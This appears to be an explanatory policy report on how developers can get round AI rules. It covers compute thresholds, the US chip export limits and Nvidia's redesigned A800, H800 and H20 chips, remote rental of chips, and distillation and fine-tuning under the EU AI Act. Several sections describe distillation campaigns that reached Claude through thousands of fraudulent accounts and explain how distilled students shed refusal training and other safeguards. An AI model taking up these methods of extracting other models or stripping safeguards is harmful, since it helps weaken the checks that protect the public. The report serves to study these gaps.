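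Some proposed treaties would turn the computing threshold into a ban. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft that would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed computing cap. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, published a fuller draft with specific limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the amount that triggers the EU presumption, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

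The institute's draft also tries to stop developers from designing around the computing limit. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so a fixed limit weakens over time. The draft would therefore restrict some research into more efficient training and require governments to register computing clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Restricting research would be much harder to enforce and justify than counting chips, but without it the limit would have to be lowered repeatedly. No government has adopted either draft.

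### The chip limits of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added an entry for certain chips, 3A090, to the US list of controlled goods. Exporters needed a licence to send these chips to China, and the government would normally refuse it.

The entry covered only chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and perform at least 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, as eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* reports. BIS multiplied the operations by the number of bits in each, which gives a threshold of 4,800.

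Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. The limit on data exchange was meant to restrict the controls to chips designed to be networked in data centres and supercomputers, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank quoted in EIS's *Nvidia shipping replacement GPU to China after US ban* (2022). Ordinary graphics chips would stay on sale.

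A chip outside the entry could still be controlled, because the same rule restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers. It defined these as systems with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision computing power, or 200 of single-precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. That control depends on what the buyer builds, so redesigning the chip doesn't necessarily avoid it.

### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly reaching the rule's limit. Its replacement for China, the A800, ran at 400 and was otherwise much the same. Nvidia said the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, so work on it began before the rule took effect on 21 October, the date in Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. The government had warned Nvidia by letter in August that the A100 would need a licence.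 By 15 November, less than six weeks after BIS released the rule, the A800 was in Chinese distributors' catalogues. The Express Tribune found at least two big Chinese server makers offering it, one of them in a product that had previously used the A100.

Nvidia was open about the A800's purpose. It told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit, which mattered because the rule also covered chips that a buyer could reprogram to run faster.

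In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with its newer H100. AleksandarK, in *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market*, described the Chinese version, the H800, as having restrictions similar to the A800's. These are the figures for each chip, using Nvidia's published specifications and BIS's method of multiplying operations by bits:

| Chip | Processing performance | Data exchange (GB/s) | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
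|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Outside | Controlled |
| H100 | about 16,000 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | about 16,000 | 400 | Outside | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Outside | Outside |

The table shows why Nvidia cut the speed of data exchange. The A100 was only 4% over the processing limit, so a small cut in processing power would also have worked. But the H100 would have had to lose more than two thirds of its processing power. Slowing its data exchange took it outside the entry without reducing that power.

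The H800 was still good enough to train leading models. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. Its engineers put a lot of work into reducing the data that the chips had to exchange, so the slower connections did make training harder.

### The new measure of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the limits on 17 October 2023, a year after the first rule and seven months after the H800 appeared. BIS had learned that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped data exchange as a condition, which put the A800 and H800 back under control, and added a measure called performance density.

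Density is a chip's processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a designer divides a powerful chip into three, each part has a third of the performance and a third of the area, so its density is the same as before. The new rule controlled data-centre chips in either of two groups:

- The strictest control covered a performance of 4,800 or more, or a performance of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
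- A lighter one covered a performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2, in both cases below 5.92. Sellers could ship these to China if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days.

The rules exempted chips "not designed or marketed" for data centres if their performance was below 4,800. The seller's marketing was therefore part of the test, as it is for human consumption under the US analogue law, but a gaming label could not exempt a chip at or above the cap. Nvidia's fastest gaming card was above the cap, and in December 2023 the company released a slightly slower version for China.

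Companies told BIS that there were several ways to calculate the processing figure used in its 2022 limit, so the new rule defined the figure more precisely.

### The H20

In November 2023, within a month of the new rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia was preparing another chip for China, the H20. Its performance was 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lighter control began. Its density was about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip with that performance would have been controlled. The rule no longer limited the speed of data exchange, so Nvidia could restore it to 900 gigabytes per second.

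Nvidia cut far more from the H20 than from the A800. The H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing power, so it was far less useful for training. But it had fast memory, which helps a trained model answer users quickly and which the rule did not cover. The 2023 rule therefore worked better than the first one, although it still left Nvidia a chip to sell.

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the line to enable AI, she would control it the next day. The government controlled the H20 in April 2025, 17 months after the first report of the chip and under a different president. It told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its speed of memory or data exchange. This was closer to listing an item than to setting a threshold. It was possible because a single, known company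 made the chip, whereas governments can't write to the makers of HHC.

According to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026), which cites Nvidia, the United States allowed some H20 sales in August 2025, four months after restricting them. In February 2026, it also allowed sales of small quantities of the H200 to designated Chinese customers. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100 and almost seven times that of the H20. Nvidia no longer had to design below a limit, because the government was licensing a chip far above it.

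In the quarter to 26 July 2026, licensed H200 shipments to China still brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and the company called itself practically excluded from that market. US restrictions were only part of the reason, since the Chinese authorities had also discouraged companies from buying the H20.

### Nvidia, the rule-makers and their critics

Nvidia's legal position was strong because the government had published a limit, and the company stayed below it and said so openly. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, repeatedly argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States. That month, President Trump similarly said that selling weaker chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

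BIS treated the problem as a fault in its own measure and did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the 2022 rule. It described the density limit as a way to prevent "technical workarounds". This diagnosis was reasonable, because BIS had wrongly assumed in 2022 that slower connections would make a chip much worse for training.

Other critics thought the controls went too far. One told BIS that broad rules would lead foreign companies to design American parts out of their products. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. A better measure of chip performance cannot prevent this displacement to other suppliers. BIS answered that it would watch for signs of companies designing out American content.

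Many members of Congress think the rules are too weak, and their main complaint in 2026 was about access to chips that Nvidia had not redesigned.

### Smuggling chips and renting them

The A800 and H20 were lawful exports when Nvidia sold them, whereas a smuggled H100 is a controlled chip that reaches China without a licence, through a false customer or a third country. In October 2023, BIS responded to smuggling by requiring licences for exports to more than 40 additional countries, but this did not affect chips below the limits.

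A Chinese company can rent controlled chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, without the chips entering China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes previous BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If that is even roughly right, renting matters more than the H20 did, though rented capacity is hard to observe.

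Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, rents computing power to Chinese customers and is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). US officials began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. As of November 2026, the Commerce Department had not put it on the Entity List, and the commerce secretary faced criticism for this. That month a former OpenAI researcher claimed that four Chinese developers had built their latest models with Nvidia chips barred from export to China. His claim, even if true, does not show whether they smuggled the chips or rented them.

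In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on renting remote access to GPUs. Its rule came 37 months later and took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

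The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows it will give companies based in China or another restricted country access to a total of more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is the power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit includes linked data centres and access through an intermediary, so dividing a contract between connected sites doesn't avoid it. If a data centre will not identify its customers well enough, the rule presumes the supplier knows a licence is needed, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Data centres already providing this much computing to such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Services that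 only recommend products or content are exempt.

BIS's power to do this is less certain. It had supported a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought the law had to change, and the House of Representatives had passed such a bill. WilmerHale describes the new rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority, because it regulates a service that foreign companies provide as well as chip exports.

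## Can distillation move a listed model's abilities into an unlisted one?

Distillation, or training one AI model on the outputs of another, can give a model some of the abilities of a much larger one with very little computing. The EU and the American states set their thresholds by training compute, so a developer could in principle build a model below the threshold that does much of what a model above it does. No published case shows a developer doing this to avoid a threshold. In the known cases, US companies and officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, and distillation weakens the limits on chip exports instead.

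### How a student model learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the fullest form of distillation, a developer runs a strong model (the teacher) and a weaker one (the student) on the same text, and adjusts the student until its probabilities match the teacher's. At each step the training program measures the mismatch with this formula, called the loss:

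L = Σ p(w) × ln [p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) is the probability the teacher gives to token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two models' probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The program adds up the losses over a batch of text, changes the student's weights slightly to reduce the total, and moves on to the next batch.

Suppose only three tokens are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss is about 0.18. To bring it to zero, the student has to raise the first probability and lower the other two, while keeping the second twice as high as the third. It therefore learns which token is most likely and how the teacher ranks the others. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google, who popularised the method in 2015, also flattened both sets of probabilities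 during training so that the student would learn more from the unlikely tokens.

The simpler form uses only the teacher's written answers. The developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the good answers and trains the student to write them. If the teacher wrote the first of the three tokens, the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, and the student learns only to make that token more likely. Over many answers the teacher's choices reflect its probabilities, so the student moves towards the same result but needs more examples.

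Matching probabilities requires the teacher's weights or an interface that provides all its probabilities, and it is much easier if both models divide text into the same tokens. Companies that sell access to their models usually return only text, with at most a few of the most likely alternatives for each token, so this form of distillation is mainly useful to a company that owns the teacher. Training on written answers requires only an account and either permission to use it or a way to do so without permission.

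A teacher can also grade the student's answers, or write exercises that the student practises on by trial and error. Companies and officials usually call all of these methods distillation.

### How much compute does distillation add?

This example uses hypothetical figures, not estimates of any real model. A developer collects 16 million exchanges, each a question and its answer, averaging 2,000 tokens, for a total of 32 billion tokens. The student model uses 100 billion parameters, or weights, for each token. These are its active weights, because many large models use only some of their weights at a time.

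Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to run the model and four to work out how to change it. One pass through the data therefore uses 32 billion × 100 billion × 6, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 0.2% of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Five passes would add only 1% of the threshold.

The student's earlier training matters far more. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and had 37 billion active parameters, which by the same rule comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The student in the example, trained on the same amount of text, would have used 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP before distillation, and distillation would not take it over the threshold. If it had been trained on 17 trillion tokens, it would already have been over the threshold before distillation.

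The EU's count includes this earlier training. The introductory text of the AI Act lists pre-training, the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning among the activities that count. A teacher's answers are synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote. The Act is less clear about whether a developer must count the computing that another company's model used to write them, and an outsider could hardly know the amount. This would rarely matter, because even a teacher with a trillion active parameters would need only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to produce all 32 billion tokens, less than 1% of the threshold.

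Distillation therefore can't take a model off the list once its compute has put it there, but it can make an unlisted model more capable without adding enough compute to put it on the list. The Commission could still designate such a model for its capabilities. The laws of California and New York rely more heavily on the compute threshold.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so limits on chips also limit copying. But the teacher's owner does the computing that produces the answers. The 2,048 H800 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 could finish the student's pass in the example above in about eight hours, even at a third of their top speed. The argument is stronger for the student's earlier training and for practice by trial and error, in which the student has to write many attempts at each exercise.

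### The companies' accusations

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the most detailed account on 23 February 2026. It accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers without permission. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a larger accusation that Anthropic made against Alibaba in a June letter to US lawmakers.

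| Company accused | Exchanges | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, image recognition |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Claude's abilities, to improve its Qwen models |

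MiniMax was responsible for about four fifths of the exchanges in the February account, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, for less than 1%. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, and could compare the traffic with the company's published plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

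The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used more than 25,000 accounts. Under the assumptions in the example above, training once on all 28.8 million exchanges would still use less than 0.4% of the compute specified in the EU threshold.

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with "high confidence", using internet addresses and other records of the requests. In Moonshot's case the records matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject. But Google and OpenAI also reported campaigns by Chinese companies in February, according to Uren. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. By April the three American companies had started to share information about such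 activity.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic counted seven Chinese laboratories in it, including the phone maker Xiaomi, ThePrint reported. One case involved Anthropic's most capable class of models.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected by about 90 to 99%. The safeguards mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes out before an answer. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and reported a false alarm rate below 0.1%. Anthropic calls the evidence early. It can measure only the campaigns it detects, so the 90 to 99% figure would leave out distillers who have learned to look like ordinary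 customers.

### Washington's response

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, released a memorandum on what he called adversarial distillation. According to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026), he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns and promised that the government would work with American companies to identify them. The memorandum also committed officials to "explore" ways of holding the offenders accountable, which Uren mocked as a promise to think about acting. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from an American think tank, called for specific accountability mechanisms and for policy on the link between distillation and access to chips.

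The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would have the government assess these campaigns, publish a list of the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a draft that covered entities in China and Russia. Penalties could include being placed on the Entity List. U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) limits its purpose to protecting closed-source, American-owned models.

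The bill would thus create a new control list of companies rather than models. A student model would remain as lawful to use as before, and an Entity List designation would not by itself stop Americans from downloading it. A developer could also get around the list by collecting answers through a reseller or a new firm.

The bill is not law, and Hansen (2026) was still urging Washington to pass it on 15 November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The government had also not used its existing powers to list any company over distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. In mid-June the Commerce Department was preparing to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according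 to Uren. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote in July that such listings would be "on the table" when distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property.

Part of the difficulty is legal. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A company that uses it to copy a rival's model may break the rival's terms of use, but no American law defines when this becomes an attack. A House bill of October 2026, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would give the government's standards institute 180 days to work out a definition with the industry, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). The resulting standards would be voluntary.

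Chinese developers are also unsure where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. In recent months some have asked their industry ministry to clarify, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by The Straits Times.

The United States for a time controlled exports of two models by name, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but those controls ended on or shortly before 30 June 2026. Uren thinks they probably would have prevented distillation, but only because they kept nearly everybody from using the models. He expects anything weaker to fail, because distillers rely on a much larger grey market. Students, programmers and hobbyists in China also pay resellers for access to American models, and some resellers sell records of the conversations to Chinese developers, so closing one company's accounts would not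 stop the trade.

Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen of two US House committees urged the government in November 2026 to ban Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. Their investigation found that Airbnb used Alibaba's models for customer support and that Anysphere, an American maker of coding software, had built its main model on one from Moonshot. If the distillation accusations are right, some abilities of American models have returned to American companies through these Chinese models.

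### How much ability transfers?

DeepSeek published one of the clearest comparisons in January 2025, with its R1 model as the teacher. It fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped to produce. It also took one of the same starting models, Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters, and trained it by trial and error without a teacher's answers. These are the scores, in per cent:

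| Test | Without a teacher | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The student closed about 78% of the gap in mathematics, 66% in programming and 43% in science, though R1 had about 20 times as many parameters in total. The 78% figure is rough because the mathematics test has only 30 questions. The student may have closed less of the gap in science because science questions require factual knowledge, which a small model has less room to store. Methods of working through a problem seem to transfer more easily.

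This experiment probably shows more transfer than an outsider could achieve with the same number of examples, because DeepSeek owned the teacher and could read all of its reasoning. American companies hide some or all of their models' reasoning. This explains why DeepSeek, as Anthropic found, asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and why Anthropic's October safeguards focus on the reasoning. A student larger than 32 billion parameters could probably absorb more, though.

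Kratsios concedes in his memorandum that foreign developers cannot replicate the full capabilities of the American models by copying them, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). They can, however, release much cheaper products that seem to match the originals on "select benchmarks", according to ASIS International.

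After reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, Reuters similarly concluded that distillation preserves selected skills in smaller models but cannot reproduce a leading model or remove the need for advanced chips. The projects it described had narrow aims. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. They warned that developers who relied too much on distillation would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A February 2026 paper described using an OpenAI model to teach a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents on a programming problem.

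### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI?

American officials make a much stronger claim about the industry as a whole. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the "core" of their development. They estimated that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed part of the gap with American ones.

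Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed. They told Reuters that distillation was one factor, alongside progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The published quantities do not settle this. A few billion tokens are very few beside the trillions used in a large model's initial training, but developers use them in the last stages, where a small amount of good material can change what a model does. DeepSeek's comparison shows that the effect can be large. Anthropic's figure of 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek is much harder to reconcile with the agencies' claim. At 2,000 tokens each, they come to 300 million tokens, enough to improve particular skills but not to account for an entire model. DeepSeek may have collected far more from OpenAI and Google, or through accounts that nobody traced.

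The dates in the agencies' case against DeepSeek are also a problem. The agencies claim that DeepSeek used 12 American models to train V3 and R1, which came out in December 2024 and January 2025. At least eight of the 12 came out later, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Data from these eight or more models could have gone only into later versions. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But DeepSeek had stated that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

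China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as common practice, including in the United States. It accused Washington of seeking a monopoly and threatened countermeasures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The foreign ministry credited China's progress to its own scientific strength. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai see the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open models. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to a US official. They made no specific commitment.

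The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, but that doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts and broken terms of use. The number of false accounts also doesn't show how much the student models gained. Anthropic's new safeguards may provide better evidence of that. If they work as well as the company claims, and other American developers adopt similar ones, models that depend heavily on distillation should improve more slowly. If Chinese models keep up anyway, the two people who spoke to Reuters were probably right.

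Bessent argued in September that Chinese companies "can never get ahead" by distilling American models. A student model can beat its teacher on a particular test if it also learns from other teachers or by trial and error, but a company that only copied would always depend on another company's next release to improve.

### Which safeguards are lost?

Governments place duties on the largest models mainly because of dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the original. Part of the reason is that many safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, which a student doesn't acquire by training on the answers. The teacher may also have been trained to refuse certain requests, but the student learns this only if its training examples include refusals, and a developer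 who wants useful answers has reason to leave them out.

Dangerous abilities may not transfer so easily. The distiller would have to collect examples of them, and a teacher model that refuses to help with a weapon supplies none. General skills such as coding are harder to separate from harmful uses. Anthropic says Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, distilled the cyber abilities of leading American models while developing its own model. In its letter about Alibaba, Anthropic warned that distillation would help Chinese companies reach the cyber abilities of its Mythos Preview model sooner, but how much sooner is hard to estimate.

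This makes the EU's power to designate a model by its capabilities more important and harder to use. If Kratsios is right, a distilled model can match its teacher on selected benchmarks and still fall short elsewhere. A regulator who relied on those scores could place heavy duties on a model that lacks the abilities those duties are meant to address. It could also miss a model with mediocre general scores and one dangerous skill. To avoid these errors, the regulator would have to test for the relevant abilities directly, which is slower than adding up compute.

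## Can fine-tuning or splitting keep an AI system off a list?

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model rarely takes on the original developer's duties under the EU's AI Act, even if the new version is much better at some tasks. The European Commission sets the threshold for modifications at one third of the compute that went into the original model, and few come near it. Whether splitting a system avoids the rules depends on how it is split. EU rules count all the compute that went into a single set of weights, whichever company used it, but they do not add together separate models that work together or include the compute a model uses after its release. Developers already fine-tune, combine and extend models for ordinary commercial reasons, so evasion would be hard to tell from normal engineering.

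### The one-third rule

Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can turn an existing model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat anything the original provider does to a model after starting the main training run as part of the same model, so the provider cannot avoid its duties by releasing a fine-tuned version under a new name. Another company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

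Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which puts the line at 10^25. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10^23 FLOP has used 0.3% of the original compute and 1% of the compute needed to reach the line. That may still be a lot of training. If the model has 300 billion active parameters, 10^23 FLOP is enough for one pass through about 56 billion tokens. That is roughly the amount of text in the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange.

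The same run has different legal results for different originals:

| Original model's compute (FLOP) | Line for a modifier (FLOP) | A 10^23 run as a share of the original | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 0.3% | No |
| 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 3% | No |
| 2 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 50% | Yes |
| Unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | Unknown | No |
| Unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | Unknown | Yes |

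The last two rows apply when the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it. For a model far above 10^25, such a modifier faces a stricter threshold than one that knows the figure.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because a large model needs more compute than a small one to learn from the same amount of text. A fixed threshold would cover a modest change to a large model but miss a thorough change to a small one. However, the duties exist mainly because of what the largest models can do, and outsiders can change those models the most without becoming providers.

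A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties.

The one-third rule leaves a gap just below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. If training a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company uses 2 × 10^24 more to modify it, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The addition is only 22% of the original, which is less than a third, so by the indicator the second company is not a provider. The original developer would have had to notify the Commission if it had done the same work itself. The gap exists for any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding a third to 7.5 × 10^24 gives 10^25. The Commission could still decide that such a modifier is a provider,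 since one third is only an indicator and the guidelines do not bind it or anyone else in court.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's note, advises companies to keep track of small changes in case they add up to a new model. The guidelines do not settle what happens when several unrelated companies each add 20% in turn. They are clearer about customers who fine-tune a model through its owner's online service. Who controls the weights is an important factor, so the change may count as the owner's.

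### Has the guideline changed?

The threshold changed before the Commission adopted it. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the draft of April 2025 would have made a company a provider if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The 10^23 run in the example would have used more than 30 times that amount. The final version, three months later, set the threshold for the same model over 3,000 times higher.

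The one-third rule appears to have stayed the same since then. In April 2026 the European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave that fraction and said that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to both April 2026 and July 2026, probably by mistake, since the Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

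Any revision is more likely to start with the 10^25 threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, and that tens of models were about to pass it. The Commission had not committed to a change. If it raised the threshold, the one for modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute would rise too, because it is set at a third of the 10^25 threshold.

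The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests concerned safety, security, copyright and summaries of training data, not who counts as the provider of a modified model.

### How much ability does later training add?

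The one-third rule assumes that a little extra compute changes a model only a little. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) tested a similar assumption against earlier experiments. They estimated that fine-tuning raises a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original compute. They recommended that American rules count fine-tuning that uses more than 15% of the original compute, less than half the Commission's figure. They also found that fine-tuning can greatly improve a model at narrow tasks, such as mathematics, but usually does little for its general abilities. They warned that the experiments were not designed to measure savings in compute.

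DeepSeek's R1, the teacher in its distillation comparison, shows a much larger gain. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, mostly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. It later reported that this took about $294,000 of chip time, compared with $5.6 million for V3's final training run, or about 5%. These are the scores DeepSeek published, in per cent:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
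| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2 | 65.9 |

The cost leaves out earlier experiments, and the tests favour the kind of reasoning R1 was trained on. Even so, further training with 5% of the original compute doubled the mathematics score. The 2% estimate and the R1 results are compatible, because they cover different abilities and the methods had improved in the meantime. Together they suggest that no fixed fraction of compute reliably marks a significant change.

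Under the Commission's reading, R1 and V3 are the same model because DeepSeek made both from one main training run. But V3's weights are public, so another company could have turned V3 into R1. At 5%, that work would have been far below the one-third line, even though the change in ability was plainly significant. The Commission's indicator and the principle behind it would therefore have led to opposite results.

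Some lawyers would consider the kind of change as well as the compute used. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg (2025) that treats new instructions, links to a document store and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial changes. Extensive fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and removing a model's safeguards would be substantial. Unlike the compute test, this would cover a change that takes little compute but makes a model much more dangerous. However, companies would find it harder to know in advance whether a change was substantial, a problem chemists also face under the US analogue law. A regulator could instead measure how far the modified model's answers differ from the original's, but it would still have to decide how much difference makes a new model.

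### Derivatives of open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and publish the result. When Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in April 2025, it said that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of its Qwen family. That is about a hundred times the number of new psychoactive substances that the EUDA monitors. Many of the derivatives are probably trivial, such as compressed copies, so the figure exaggerates the variety. But regulators who listed models by name would still have to include each copy or explain why they didn't need to, and anyone could upload another the next day.

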